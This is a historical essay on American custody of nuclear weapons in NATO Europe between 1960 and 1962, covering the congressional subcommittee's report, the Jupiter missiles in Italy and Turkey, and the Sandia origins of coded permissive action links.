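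The members also worried about accidents, which they thought were becoming more likely, and believed that Europe had too few Americans trained to deal with the nuclear material afterwards. They recommended writing training manuals in the crews' own languages and protecting the weapons against radiography, which a spy could use to photograph the inside of a bomb without opening it. The American guards were a possible risk too, since a deranged individual with access to a warhead could be one of them. Holifield recalled in 1962 that the subcommittee had criticized the selection and training of custodial personnel, and that a later inspection found "great improvement", with more attention to emotional stability and background checks.

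The report proposed the new means of arming and disarming to guard against unauthorized use. The Department of Defense history, written in 1978, uses the later name and describes the proposal as a permissive action link on all weapons in NATO Europe. In 1962 Holifield described it as "electronic devices", and by then he was objecting that the administration had gone further than the committee intended.

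The subcommittee wanted two complete communications networks, one for the United States and one for NATO, so that allied indecision in an emergency could not change the signals. It also complained that conventional forces might overrun NATO troops at the border while they waited for SACEUR's permission to fire nuclear weapons. Its preferred remedy was more conventional troops. Almost all of the members' distrust was directed at the allies. They still wanted allied forces to be less able to act without American permission, and they wanted that permission to arrive faster and without allied interference.

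### "Fictional" custody and the law

The State Department's summary uses the word "fictional" three times to describe the subcommittee's view of existing custody. Ramey and Anderson had both already written of "fictions" in the spring of 1960. On the tour, the subcommittee saw for itself that Americans were present at the sites and held the weapons on paper, while allied crews operated the aircraft and missiles to which the weapons were attached.

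In one of its three legal objections, the report expressed "serious doubt" that the "limited possession" exercised by American custodians at alert positions complied with section 92's ban on foreign possession. The members did not call the alert illegal, and they could hardly have proved that it was, because the Act defined neither "transfer" nor "possess." The State Department had already told Anderson that armed aircraft on the ground satisfied the custody requirements, and that the President had constitutional authority to let them take off once an attack was imminent.

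The report's argument about what Congress had been told was stronger. In 1958 the Defense Department had assured Congress that nuclear components would stay apart from the aircraft, and the alert contradicted that assurance however section 92 is interpreted.

The last part of the charge concerned procedure, on which the subcommittee documented a good deal. It found that the agreements for cooperation, which Congress could block, mattered relatively little. Defense planning, the training of allied crews and the preparation of units to use nuclear weapons went on mainly under other arrangements that Congress did not review, many of them between military services. The United States had concluded stockpile agreements with two countries, including the technical details between the services, before it had agreements for cooperation with them. Allied crews were receiving very little secret data,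 even where the United States had already given it to their governments. The subcommittee asked whether the 1958 amendment allowing more of this data to be shared had been necessary at all.

The report recommended that if the executive wanted to keep the alert procedures, or any others that gave allies a measure of joint possession, it should propose a change in the law and defend it at hearings. The rules on custody should be in agreements between governments, which Congress could review, with any secret details in classified annexes. The report also said that the Defense Department should tell the committee about major decisions when it made them, and that waiting to be asked did not comply with the law. The committee had heard about Norstad's alert only after it took effect.

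The subcommittee then set out six possibilities for who should hold the weapons:

1. The United States would have complete possession of the weapons.
2. The United States would return to keeping the warhead, or its nuclear component, apart from the aircraft or missile, as Congress had expected in 1958.
3. The existing "fictional" custody would continue, with elements of joint possession and control between the United States and the host country.
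4. The United States and NATO as a body would have openly acknowledged joint possession of weapons on alert, through task forces drawn from several countries.
5. The United States would transfer the weapons, or control over them, to an independent NATO task force.
6. The United States would transfer weapons to individual countries, on terms that differed from one to another.

The list runs roughly from the most American control to the least. Returning the weapons to separate storage would have settled the legal dispute at once, but it would have sacrificed the readiness for which Norstad had created the alert. The joint force resembles the one in Ramey's draft amendment of June 1960. Creating an independent NATO force or giving weapons to individual countries would have required Congress to repeal the rule that the Joint Committee had spent the year defending.

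None of the six recommendations mentions a lock. The report treated unauthorized use as a technical problem at the bases and possession as a constitutional problem for Congress. A lock could make the existing arrangement safer, and therefore easier to continue, but the arrangement would still be a fiction in the subcommittee's sense. The members wanted the executive branch to consider all six recommendations urgently. They especially wanted them to reach Dean Acheson, the former Secretary of State, who was leading Kennedy's review of NATO policy.

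### The State Department's reply

State Department officials wrote their appraisal within about a week of receiving the report. The National Security Archive lists the Office of Special Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters (1961) as its author, dates it to around February, and notes that the copy bears an incorrect September date.

The officials wrote that committee members on their tours "found what many of them hoped to find", examples supporting their preconceptions about loose American custody. They described the committee's work as a "foraging expedition" into the most sensitive arrangements of foreign policy, and said it was moving into political and economic questions that belonged to other committees. They also thought the committee assumed that only Britain was reliable enough for land-based weapons and nuclear cooperation. In its report, the committee had even asked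 whether the whole alliance needed re-evaluating. The officials thought its criticisms had far-reaching political complications, even though the members said they wanted to strengthen NATO.

This argument has some merit. In a speech to the House in February 1960, nine months before the tour, Holifield had already warned against solving the custody problem by "subterfuge" or "a calculated program of deceit". The committee also had an interest in the outcome, since its recommendations would have brought many more agreements to Congress, and therefore to the committee itself.

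The trip to Europe moved Holifield from a fairly lenient view of the parked aircraft to the stricter one held by Anderson, who was not one of the five who went. At the Genie hearing, Holifield had been willing to accept a custodian beside the plane. After seeing the alert himself, he signed a report that doubted whether it was consistent with the law, and in 1962 he was still telling Lemnitzer that possession had in effect passed to the allies in some cases.

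The appraisal also disputes none of the subcommittee's facts, and the officials who wrote it were in a poor position to do so. The Pentagon had only just sent them the technical arrangements for the bases, and the regulations they received late in 1960 lacked the detail in the subcommittee's report, as the State Department acknowledged in a paper of 28 February. The officials also wanted to prepare whoever had to testify for an agreement to share weapons data with Italy, which was pending before Congress over Holifield's objections.

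Marvin Stern, a Pentagon official with no stake in the committee's quarrel, had been studying the safety of strategic weapons inside the United States and reached a similar conclusion. He told Acheson on 21 February that the problems there were serious and would be worse for weapons deployed in support of NATO, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*. A Mr. Millar from the department's European bureau also attended, presumably the same John Millar whom Norstad had stopped in Paris.

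Norstad visited the alert bases himself the following month. At Volkel he mainly wanted to know how the launch order reached the squadron and what would prevent an unauthorized release, and he asked for a second check on everyone who issued a command. He told the officers there that command and control had become "an important political problem". He said the military had to provide the double checks because otherwise "our political masters will do it for us", perhaps with delays that would make the system ineffective.

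## Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, 1960–62

The Jupiter ballistic missile worried the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy even more than the aircraft on alert. Nobody could recall a Jupiter after launch, and its warhead was nearly a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States placed thirty of the missiles in Italy and fifteen in Turkey. When American officials planned the first coded locks in the spring of 1962, they put the Jupiter first on the list.

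### The missile and its crews

The Jupiter had the same 1,500-mile range and 1.44-megaton yield as the Thor. According to *Jupiter (SM-78/PGM-19A)*, a chapter from a history of American missiles, the Army designed it to move by road within hours. The Air Force, which took over the program, saw little to gain from mobility and chose fixed sites. A squadron had fifteen missiles in five groups of three, with several miles between groups. Each sixty-foot missile stood upright in the open, with metal panels around its base so that the crew could work in bad weather. Launching it took about fifteen minutes, most of which the crew spent loading 49 tons of liquid oxygen and kerosene. One officer and two crewmen in a trailer controlled all three missiles in a group.

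Like the Thor, the Jupiter was kept with a complete warhead attached, so anyone who wanted to misuse one would not have had to break into a bunker or mount the warhead. The main physical safeguard was the American officer's part in the launch.

Italy agreed to take two Jupiter squadrons in late 1958, on condition that Italians operate the missiles. Its airmen began training in Texas the following May. The first three missiles, at Gioia del Colle in the south, went on alert in July 1960, and both squadrons were fully operational by June 1961.

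Turkey accepted similar terms in October 1959, but to save time it let American airmen operate the missiles until its own crews were ready. At first, therefore, Americans in Turkey both held the warheads and operated the missiles. The squadron at Çiğli, near Izmir, became operational in March 1962, according to the National Security Archive.

A coup would therefore have been more dangerous in Italy than in Turkey, at least at first. Italian rebels who won over a launch crew would have had trained men and an armed missile, and would have needed only the American officer's cooperation or his equipment. Turkish rebels would also have needed people who knew how to launch a Jupiter, but that difference would have disappeared as Turkish crews took over.

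### Sabotage, coups and too few guards

Holifield visited an Italian Jupiter base on his tour of Europe in late 1960 and came away believing it was highly vulnerable. His subcommittee's report of February 1961 proposed new measures to guard against sabotage and shield the missiles. It opposed building the five Turkish sites and suggested offering NATO Polaris, the US Navy's submarine-launched missile, instead.

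Holifield also thought there were too few American custodians. This was hard to fix because the Italian missiles stood in ten separate groups. Keeping even one American on duty at each group around the clock would have taken thirty people on eight-hour shifts, and the committee was already worried about having only one American among an Italian crew.

The members considered both host countries politically unstable. They had better evidence for Turkey, where the army had overthrown the government in May 1960, the same month that American and Turkish officials reached a technical agreement on the missiles. Italy changed governments often, but through parliament, and the Christian Democrats led each new coalition. These changes did not show that Italian officers were likely to seize a missile site.

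A coded lock would have dealt with only some of these objections. It could make a captured missile useless to a mutinous crew or a hostile new government, but a saboteur could wreck the missile without a code. Polaris would have removed the dangers of both sabotage on land and a coup, because its missiles would be at sea with American crews.

Kennedy read the report, as Holifield announced that March, but let the Turkish deployment go ahead. He made the decision in late spring 1961, after receiving conflicting advice. In *The Other Missiles of October* (1997), the historian Philip Nash attributes it largely to worry about American credibility. Nash writes that Kennedy had just met Khrushchev in Vienna, a crisis over Berlin was developing, and the administration did not want to damage relations with Turkey.

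### The Italian cooperation agreement

The committee's doubts about the Jupiters led to a dispute over an agreement with Italy on cooperation in the military uses of atomic energy. American and Italian officials signed it on 3 December 1960, while Holifield's group was touring Europe. On 6 January 1961 Holifield asked the administration not to send it to Congress yet. He cited the cost and vulnerability of the Jupiter bases, the possibility of coups and the shortage of custodians, and said the committee needed time to re-evaluate NATO. Eisenhower sent the agreement anyway on 17 January, three days before he left office.

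Congress then had the usual sixty days to block it. The State Department, now under Kennedy, did not want a pause either. In a February memorandum to the Secretary of State, *Executive Branch Position on Further Negotiation of Pending Atomic Cooperation*, Assistant Secretary Foy Kohler recommended continuing similar negotiations with other allies "without deliberate delay". He advised that if the committee asked, officials should reply that carrying out the agreements would depend on current policy reviews.

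Kohler was also the first witness at the open hearing on 9 March, which followed a closed session on 1 March. *Agreement for Cooperation with Italy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (1961), the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's printed record, shows that the agreement did much less than Holifield's objections might suggest. It let the United States give Italy the secret data and non-nuclear equipment that the 1958 amendments allowed, but no weapons, weapon parts or nuclear material. John Graham, an AEC commissioner who had been on the tour, testified that it did not cover the deployment of weapons. The first Jupiters had already been on alert in Italy for five months when the two governments signed it.

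General Loper of the Defense Department said that Italian forces could already do basic training on the delivery systems they had. But he said they could not complete their training for nuclear missions, such as those flown by aircraft, until the agreement allowed the United States to tell them how to load the weapon, test it after loading and monitor it in flight.

Senator George Aiken of Vermont asked what would happen if Italy's government changed, perhaps even in character. Kohler thought this unlikely but confirmed that the agreement would stay in force. Senator John Pastore of Rhode Island then got him to agree that this mattered less than it seemed, because the agreement permitted cooperation without requiring it and the President could stop the flow of information at any time. Loper acknowledged that the United States could not recover the information it had already handed over, and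 Holifield pointed out that an unfriendly new government would inherit it.

The hearing established that Italy would get no weapons under the agreement and that the President could cut off further help. Nobody at the open session proposed a resolution to block the agreement. The members' questions about a change of government concerned secret data, but the President's power to withhold data was no protection against a crew that already had a missile on its launch pad. Kohler left that problem to the administration's review of NATO policy, which he assured members the Italian agreement would not prejudice.

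Herbert Jehle, a physicist at George Washington University, objected to the whole approach in a letter to the committee. He argued that an army built around nuclear delivery systems is useless without warheads, so the allies would eventually pressure the United States into handing over the warheads, or make their own. Italy did neither in these years, but its government was already asking for a say over the American warheads on its territory.

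### Italy asks for a veto

The agreement on the Jupiters already required the Italian government's consent to their use. The other American nuclear weapons in Italy were there under what Kohler's memorandum called informal arrangements. In 1961 the Italians were negotiating a stockpile agreement to replace those arrangements, and they asked for the same consent requirement and for information on how many weapons the United States was storing.

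In a cable to its embassy in Rome on 27 July, the State Department (1961) opposed adding such a clause because no other stockpile agreement had one and other allies might demand the same. The department also feared that the clause would lead to requests for "physical operational control procedures" to make it effective, which could slow NATO's response in an emergency. Italy might want a physical check on American weapons, much as the United States would soon want locks on weapons in allied hands. The department preferred to argue that Italy already had a real voice through NATO's procedures.

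The Italians were not persuaded. In a September cable to Washington, Ambassador G. Frederick Reinhardt warned that the American refusal to discuss numbers had led some Italians to suspect that the United States might be planning to store more weapons in Italy than the country's defense required. Until then, he pointed out, Italy had been very cooperative. It had let American weapons in informally, and it had accepted nuclear weapons at Aviano, a base used by American aircraft, without giving even informal approval or ever asking how many there were. Reinhardt agreed with Norstad that the request for a consent clause could not "legitimately be denied", though Norstad hoped to promise only "consultation".

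On 13 January 1962 the two governments exchanged notes that gave Italy the stronger term, "consent." The U.S. Embassy in Rome's *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements* (1962) contains the texts. The stockpile agreement kept the usual division of duties, with the United States holding custody of the weapons and the host providing external security, and made Italy responsible for transporting them within the country. Italy also promised a reliable communications system, which Holifield's group had found lacking at one base on its tour. In the separate consent agreement, the governments promised that they would decide to use American nuclear weapons located in Italy "only in agreement with" each other.

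The consent agreement gave Italy a legal veto, but the veto's practical value depended on who operated the weapon. Italian crews could refuse to launch a Jupiter. At Aviano, an American commander who believed that war had started could have sent off American aircraft without any Italian taking part, and Italy's only protection would have been the signed note. Because Italians helped operate the Jupiter, it gave Italy its best protection against unilateral American use, but it was also one of the hardest weapons for the United States to secure against the Italians.

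The Italians also repeatedly raised concerns about the weapons' safety during the negotiations, according to a State Department paper on the locks that the Pentagon official Marvin Stern had proposed. The paper warned that a single accidental detonation could end the whole stockpile program. Lightning struck Jupiters four times before the US Air Force put up towers at all the sites to divert it.

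### Why the Jupiter came first

The administration's interest in locks had grown by the autumn of 1961, when a task force under General Earle Partridge reviewed the control of nuclear weapons in Europe. According to OpEdNews, the task force was satisfied with the safeguards on weapons under American control but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to other countries' forces. It also thought permissive links would strengthen controls against unauthorized use.

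The same concern probably led to the decision to start with the Jupiter the following spring, although this is an inference from the missile's features. The Jupiter combined an attached warhead, allied crews and the ability to strike the Soviet Union. The Honest John's warhead was normally in storage, and a pilot on alert still had to reach his target and carried a much less powerful bomb. The Soviet government could have mistaken a single unauthorized Jupiter launch for the start of a general war.

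The Jupiter was also a convenient weapon to start with. There were only 45 missiles, all at known sites, so technicians could modify them more easily than thousands of weapons scattered across Europe. A lock would not necessarily have delayed a launch much, because someone could enter the code during the fifteen minutes the crew spent pumping fuel. This would work only if the code arrived in time, so the lock made good communications more important.

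The main argument against giving the Jupiter priority for locks was that the missile was nearly obsolete. It sat exposed on a fixed launch pad, and a lock could not make it more likely to survive a Soviet attack. If officials were willing to use scarce early locks on such a weapon, they must have considered the danger of seizure fairly urgent.

### October 1962

Kennedy ordered locks for NATO weapons in June 1962, and four months later he learned that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba. He thought the Soviets might retaliate against the Jupiters in Turkey if the United States attacked Cuba. On 20 October he told Paul Nitze, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, to have the Joint Chiefs send the Americans at the Turkish sites new orders not to fire, even under attack, without the President's direct authorization.

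On 22 October, a few hours before Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, he asked Nitze whether this had happened. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* reconstructs the conversation. Nitze replied that the Chiefs thought the necessary instructions were already in force and objected to repeating them. But he added that, according to the Chiefs, a Soviet nuclear attack on NATO required carrying out the "EDP" immediately. When Kennedy asked what that was, Nitze said it was the European Defense Plan, "which is nuclear war".

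The Chiefs saw no conflict, because they held that nothing could be launched without a presidential order. Kennedy worried that if Soviet bombs fell on the missile sites, the men there might think the United States itself was under attack and fire. Nitze protested that they were "thoroughly indoctrinated not to fire", but Kennedy told him to send the order again.

Within an hour General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, cabled the NATO commander that the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy were not to be fired without specific authorization from the President. In an attack, nuclear or not, the American custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable the weapons" if anyone tried to fire them.

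Kennedy had been talking about Americans who might follow the war plan too quickly, but Taylor's order also covered Italian and Turkish crews, since the custodians were to act against "any attempt" to fire. A few Americans would have to disable a nuclear missile during an attack, possibly while the allied soldiers around them were trying to launch it. They could not carry out the order without their own means of disabling the weapons, which Holifield's subcommittee had recommended.

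Whether any Jupiter had a coded lock by then is not established. Technicians may have fitted a few, since the Jupiter had priority. But only four months had passed since Kennedy's directive, and he and Nitze argued about orders and training without mentioning locks. Locks were apparently still scarce the following winter. Burr and Nuti (2023), in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, write that Kennedy's requirement for them was delaying other nuclear weapons for Turkey.

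Most or all of the Jupiters probably had no locks, but Kennedy's behavior does not prove it. Even with locks, he would have needed the order if the Americans at the sites, whose judgment he doubted, held the codes.

### The withdrawal

The crisis ended partly because Robert Kennedy, the President's brother and Attorney General, secretly promised the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave Turkey in four or five months. Burr and Nuti explain that the Italian missiles had to go too, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous. The allies, who did not know about the promise, heard that the United States was modernizing NATO's forces by replacing the Jupiters with Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean.

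Norstad, who was about to leave his command, opposed the withdrawal. Taylor (1963) passed on Norstad's objections to Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara in *Withdrawal of Italian and Turkish JUPITERs*. Norstad thought removing the missiles would weaken NATO's nuclear forces and lose a useful psychological effect. He also questioned whether the United States should act unilaterally, since it had supplied the missiles through NATO. He wanted the submarines under SACEUR's operational control. Air Force leaders also objected. Nash notes that they still valued the Jupiters and did not share the civilians' concerns about command and control.

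Italy's government agreed fairly quickly. Its defense minister, Giulio Andreotti, worried about losing a role in nuclear deterrence, but the American embassy had reported in October that Italy preferred missiles at sea for political reasons. In the same report, the State Department's *Telegram 936 from Rome, October 26*, the embassy warned that any withdrawal would need very careful handling.

Turkey was harder to persuade. Its foreign minister accepted the exchange but told the American ambassador that the military had the "final word". The defense minister wanted Turks aboard the Polaris submarines, but Washington refused. In March 1963 an American general went to Ankara and promised more military aid and early delivery of fighter-bombers, and the Turkish commanders gave way. Holifield had asked who really governed the host country, and the army's influence over this decision shows why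 the question was reasonable in Turkey, even without another coup.

Polaris removed the danger that allied soldiers would seize the missiles, but it took away the allies' physical means of stopping a launch. Italian and Turkish officers could help choose Polaris targets at SACEUR's headquarters, but American crews operated the submarines. Italy's consent agreement covered weapons located in Italy, so its terms did not apply to a submarine in the Mediterranean.

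The first Polaris submarine was in position by 30 March. Crews began dismantling the Italian missiles on 1 April and the Turkish ones on 15 April. On 25 April McNamara wrote to Kennedy that the last Jupiter in Turkey had come down the day before and the last warhead would leave the country on Saturday.

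## The coded lock built at Sandia

The lock that American officials planned to fit to the Jupiters in the spring of 1962 began as a safety switch for demolition charges. An engineer at Sandia, the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratory in Albuquerque, invented it for a problem unrelated to allied pilots or rebel colonels. Several people later claimed the idea of the lock or were credited with it. Most of their claims can be true together, because one man described such a lock, another built the switch, and others saw a use for it or found it a sponsor.

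### A switch for demolition charges

Around 1960 Sandia was fitting warheads with environmental sensing devices, which are switches that stay open until they detect something that normally happens only in real use, such as the acceleration of a missile in flight. If a warhead falls off a truck, the switch should stay open, which keeps the arming circuit from closing. But soldiers carry an atomic demolition munition to its target and set it off in place, so it goes through nothing distinctive that a switch could detect.

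Donald Wilkes solved this by supplying an artificial signal. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001) describes an electromechanical switch inside the weapon's case that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. The series was a code, "but not in a cryptographic sense". It indicated that someone meant to arm the weapon, as acceleration does for a missile. The switch could also serve as a lock if the series was kept secret.

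Sandia insisted on keeping locks and safety devices separate. Both are open switches in the arming circuit, but they should close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, preferably once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target. A lock's switch should close soon after a valid order arrives, so that the crew can get ready. A single switch could not do both jobs well, so Sandia used separate hardware and gave the work to separate groups of engineers.

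### Who had the idea

Fred Iklé's is the earliest written proposal among the rival claims. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) recommended locks on the weapons themselves and wider use of environmental sensors. He later wrote, in a recollection that Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reprints, that he had recommended coded locks and a rule that two people always be in charge of critical controls. RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force heard about the study and, by Iklé's account, ordered "a blizzard of actions" that carried out every recommendation.

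That gives LeMay too much credit. By 1961 the weapons laboratories treated the two-man rule as an established safeguard, but the American bombs on allied aircraft still had no coded locks two years after Iklé's study. In October 1961 the laboratories were still asking the government to consider the locks seriously.

Iklé clearly proposed such a lock in writing first, but it is harder to say how much he influenced the one Sandia built. Agnew learned of Iklé's study only in 2012, according to *Harold M. Agnew* (2015) by Richard Garwin, a physicist who had known Agnew since graduate school and had worked on the lock for the White House.

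Iklé's ideas could have reached the Joint Committee through John Foster instead. Foster had started a research program at the Livermore laboratory by about 1958, partly in conjunction with Iklé's work, and in 1960 he was the committee's other technical consultant. His group, under Marvin Gustavson, wanted to go beyond a coded switch and make the weapon itself extremely hard to tamper with.

The laboratories competed over who would design the advanced locks. While they were drafting a joint report on weapon safety in 1961, Stevens, who was coordinating it for Sandia, tried to cut Gustavson's hard sell for the Livermore approach. Gustavson replied that he had toned it down as far as he would, and that Livermore would withdraw its endorsement if the rewording continued. A one-sentence recommendation to investigate tamper-resistant weapons stayed in the report. The AEC later gave Sandia the main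 responsibility, and by mid-1963 the Livermore work had moved there. Foster therefore has a strong claim to the ideas behind the later, more advanced locks, but a weaker one to the 1962 lock.

Agnew told Palevsky that he "conceived the idea". He wrote up his proposal after the tour of Europe, and Norris Bradbury, his director at Los Alamos, sent it on with a covering letter. Agnew then went to Donald Cotter at Sandia, because Cotter had been project engineer for the Mark 7 bomb, whose safety already worried Agnew. One reason for the worry, according to Garwin, was that on the tour the visitors had found a safety wire that someone had pulled out of a bomb and put back wrongly.

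Stevens begins the story earlier, in 1960, when Cotter and his colleague Leon Smith gave Agnew a routine briefing on Sandia's new safety components. In his account, Agnew connected the coded switch with the committee's complaint about custody when he came home from Europe that December. Stevens is not a neutral witness, since he spent his career at Sandia. He also took no part in the work on the lock, and he gives Agnew a job title for 1960 that Agnew received only in 1964. But his version explains how Sandia could produce a working model so quickly. The committee had also asked Agnew to look into electronic controls, so the meeting with the young guard probably convinced him that a lock was urgent but is unlikely to have given him the idea.

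Sandia National Laboratories' *75th History Highlights* (2024) dates the introduction of the permissive action link to 1960. That date is reasonable for the switch or the briefing, but NATO's weapons did not have the lock that year.

James Ramey, the Joint Committee's executive director, sometimes gets credit for the lock too, which annoyed Agnew. Agnew said Ramey "ramrodded this thing" by arranging for the committee to see it, but did not invent it. Agnew is probably right, since the remedy Ramey drafted in June 1960 was an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act.

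Wilkes has the best claim to having invented the device, although Agnew credits only "the Sandia guys". Agnew's contribution was to recognize that a part designed for demolition charges could address a constitutional complaint from Congress, and to persuade people who could fund it.

### Loyal Americans

Most of these accounts tie the lock to Europe. But according to the State Department record, Marvin Stern, the Pentagon official who briefed Dean Acheson on 21 February 1961, said that awareness of the command problem inside the United States had led to the "interlock-permissive link", and that the same principles could be applied in NATO.

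Stern worried about what American forces would do if their commanders were dead. A few enemy weapons could destroy the top headquarters in Washington, Omaha and Norfolk, and the order to attack might then never go out. He had found that the military did not worry about this. Officers assumed that aircraft commanders, "as loyal Americans", would know that a war was on and attack.

He saw two faults in the plan. An uncoordinated attack would miss many of its targets, and the aircraft commanders might be wrong that war had begun. Lincoln Air Force Base in Nebraska was only 40 miles from Omaha, where the Strategic Air Command had its headquarters. If a bomb went off by accident at the airfield in Omaha, a commander on alert at Lincoln could see the mushroom cloud and conclude that the Soviet Union had attacked.

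Such an accident seemed plausible. Four weeks earlier, a B-52 had lost a wing over North Carolina, and as one of its bombs fell out, lanyards pulled some of the safety devices into the armed position. Stern also worried about two kinds of people, idiots and "super patriots".

Stern described a remedy in which the attack order sent to airborne bombers included something the crew would apply to the weapon. Without it, the newer types of weapon would not function. Censors have removed the words that would show what the crew received and where it went. But Stern was speaking only about two months after Holifield's group returned from Europe, and the United States had already taken this step, so the tour is very unlikely to have led to it. His remark also makes Iklé's recollection more plausible, since the Air Force may have adopted some form of coded control for its own bombers while leaving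 the bombs in Europe as they were.

However, Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), the joint report that Stevens and Gustavson had argued over, states that coded switches "would provide" better control. This wording would be unlikely in October if such switches were already common. Stern's measure must have covered only some bombers, or he described it as finished when it was still under way.

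The report does support him about the motive. Its list of deliberate misuses begins with crews who act on faulty local intelligence or misjudge a nearby nuclear accident, which is almost exactly his Lincoln example. The list also includes enemy sabotage, psychotic action, and the takeover of weapons deployed with non-US forces. The laboratories recommended considering coded control for all weapons deployed with those forces and for all weapons on ready alert, whoever held them. They added that a code might restore the purpose of the two-man rule where one person operated the weapon alone, as an F-84F pilot did.

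The lock therefore grew out of concern about American crews as well as NATO custody. It gained a sponsor in Congress and then in the White House because of the dispute over Europe, but the engineers and Stern were thinking about American crews at least as early as they were about allied ones. When the administration later proposed locks for American-held weapons in Europe, it was returning to a concern the designers already had.

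Accounts of the name also conflict. Stevens writes that the device was first called a "prescribed" action link, and that the armed services insisted on "permissive" during the Pentagon's studies of 1961 and 1962. Garwin remembers the word as "preventive". Stern was already using "permissive" in February 1961, before the first of those studies, so the services either objected earlier than Stevens thought or chose a word already in use.

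### A demonstration with the wrong lights

Agnew and Cotter took a breadboard version of the lock, a circuit laid out in the open for testing, to the Joint Committee. They had rehearsed a demonstration in which Agnew would tell Cotter to arm the device, then announce that the red light was about to come on, and it would.

When they tried this in front of the committee, the green light came on. Agnew said in 2005, "Didn't work but we didn't tell them." He had stopped making predictions and instead told Cotter to go ahead, waited to see which light came on, and then explained to the members what it meant.

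Agnew is the only source for this story. It must have happened after the tour of Europe and before he moved to Paris, so early 1961 is the most likely date. The story does not flatter him, which makes it somewhat easier to believe. If it is true, the members who later pressed for the lock had seen a faulty device built on a sound idea, and did not know about the fault. The fault may have been as minor as two crossed wires in the display, but in the field it could have led a custodian who trusted the lights to mistake an unlocked weapon for a locked one.

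Besides the committee, the audiences included three Pentagon groups that studied the control of weapons in Europe between the spring of 1961 and the following winter. Stern led the first, General Partridge led the second, and the third met under the Defense Atomic Support Agency, which looked after nuclear weapons for all the services. Some of the studies recommended no hardware, on the grounds that better security would be enough.

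Sandia usually built working devices before any customer had asked for them, then showed them around. Smith and Cotter did this with the lock. Their display, including control boxes and batteries, weighed about 25 pounds, and they carried it aboard TWA flights from Albuquerque to Washington. Cotter explained the weapons and Smith explained the device.

Holifield also arranged for Agnew to meet Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. Garwin writes that he, Wiesner and Wiesner's assistant Spurgeon Keeny then put the lock "on a fast track in the White House". The military services resisted, but by the spring of 1962 Wiesner could tell the President what equipment was available.

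### The equipment available in 1962

Wiesner's memorandum of 29 May 1962, attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), set out what the AEC could install if the government wanted locks quickly. The equipment varied by weapon because the engineers had to fit it to weapons that already existed.

Bombs for aircraft and warheads for the longer-range missiles would get the coded switch in its new role, as an electromechanical lock that opened when it received a preset number. It was the only lock in the program built into the weapon's own electrical system.

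Some bombs were hard to refit in this way. As a stopgap, technicians would cover the socket for each bomb's arming plug with a mechanical combination lock, so that nobody could insert the plug without the combination. The plugs would go into self-destruct safes, presumably designed to ruin their contents if forced open.

The short-range weapons (the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles and the shell for the eight-inch gun) would get only the safes. The safes improved on the existing practice of withholding the plugs, because the custodian no longer had to protect the plugs with his body or his rifle.

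The program included no lock for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon for use near the front line. Wiesner explained that the weapon was too small for the available hardware and might be deployed too far forward. This was a serious gap because troops at the front were the most likely to lose touch with headquarters and to feel that they could not wait for permission.

Wiesner called the equipment "development quality" and said it left "something to be desired", though he thought it simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable. For future weapons he wanted an electronic lock built in from the start, so that the government could always choose to use it. He also wanted research on weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock, which was close to what Livermore had been arguing for.

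According to Stevens, someone had to open the first electromechanical lock on the ground, before the weapon set off for its target. Garwin describes a pilot entering the code in flight, but he is probably thinking of a later model. With the early lock, a pilot who took off on a valid order had a usable bomb, so the lock could not stop him from bombing the wrong place or ignoring a recall.

Production went quickly once the AEC authorized the funds. Stevens reports that kits for some of the missiles reached the American units guarding them about seven months later.

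### The odds of guessing

Suppose that someone has the weapon but not the number, and simply guesses. A number with n digits has 10ⁿ possible values. If all of them are equally likely and the person makes k different guesses, the chance that one is right is

k / 10ⁿ.

According to Garwin, the codes had four digits at first and six later. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so ten guesses have a one in 1,000 chance of including the right one. With six digits, that chance falls to one in 100,000.

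The formula also shows why the number of tries has to be limited. A pilot on an unauthorized flight has only minutes to guess the code, but a government that has seized a bomb can keep increasing k indefinitely. Garwin writes that too many wrong codes would lock the weapon permanently, and it would have to be remanufactured. He does not give the limit, and Wiesner does not mention one in his memorandum, so the locks of 1962 may not have had this feature.

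A rebel unit might also hold more than one weapon. Suppose it has twenty bombs, each with its own four-digit number and each allowing ten tries. The chance of opening at least one is

1 − (1 − 10/10,000)²⁰,

or about 2 percent. With six digits it falls to about 0.02 percent. Alternatively, all twenty bombs could have the same number. That would be easier to send out in a war, but a single leak would unlock every one of them. Wiesner mentioned different numbers for different weapons as an option and left the choice open.

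These figures assume that the numbers are random and secret. If an officer picks his birthday or writes the number on the wall, the figures no longer hold. Stern told Acheson about a congressman who had found the American key to a two-key system hanging on the wall of a control room. A number is easier to hide than a key, but much easier to copy. In practice, the people who know the number are a far greater risk than a stranger guessing it.

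### Who holds the number

A coded lock opens for anyone who has the number, whether or not they have a lawful order. The choice of who holds the number therefore determines whom the lock can stop. Wiesner wrote that the number could be held "at any echelon of command", including by the American custodian beside the weapon.

In this example, an allied F-84F on fifteen minutes' notice carries an American bomb, and nobody can open the bomb's lock without the number. The custodian at the base, a regional headquarters some distance away, or SACEUR could hold the number. The table shows what would happen in each case if someone tried to use the bomb without the President's permission.

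| Who acts without permission | Custodian holds the number | Regional headquarters holds it | SACEUR holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied pilot alone | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Pilot and custodian together | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Rebel colonel or host government that captures the base | Stopped only if the custodian keeps the number from them | Stopped | Stopped |
| American commander at the regional headquarters | Stopped only if the custodian refuses | Not stopped | Stopped |
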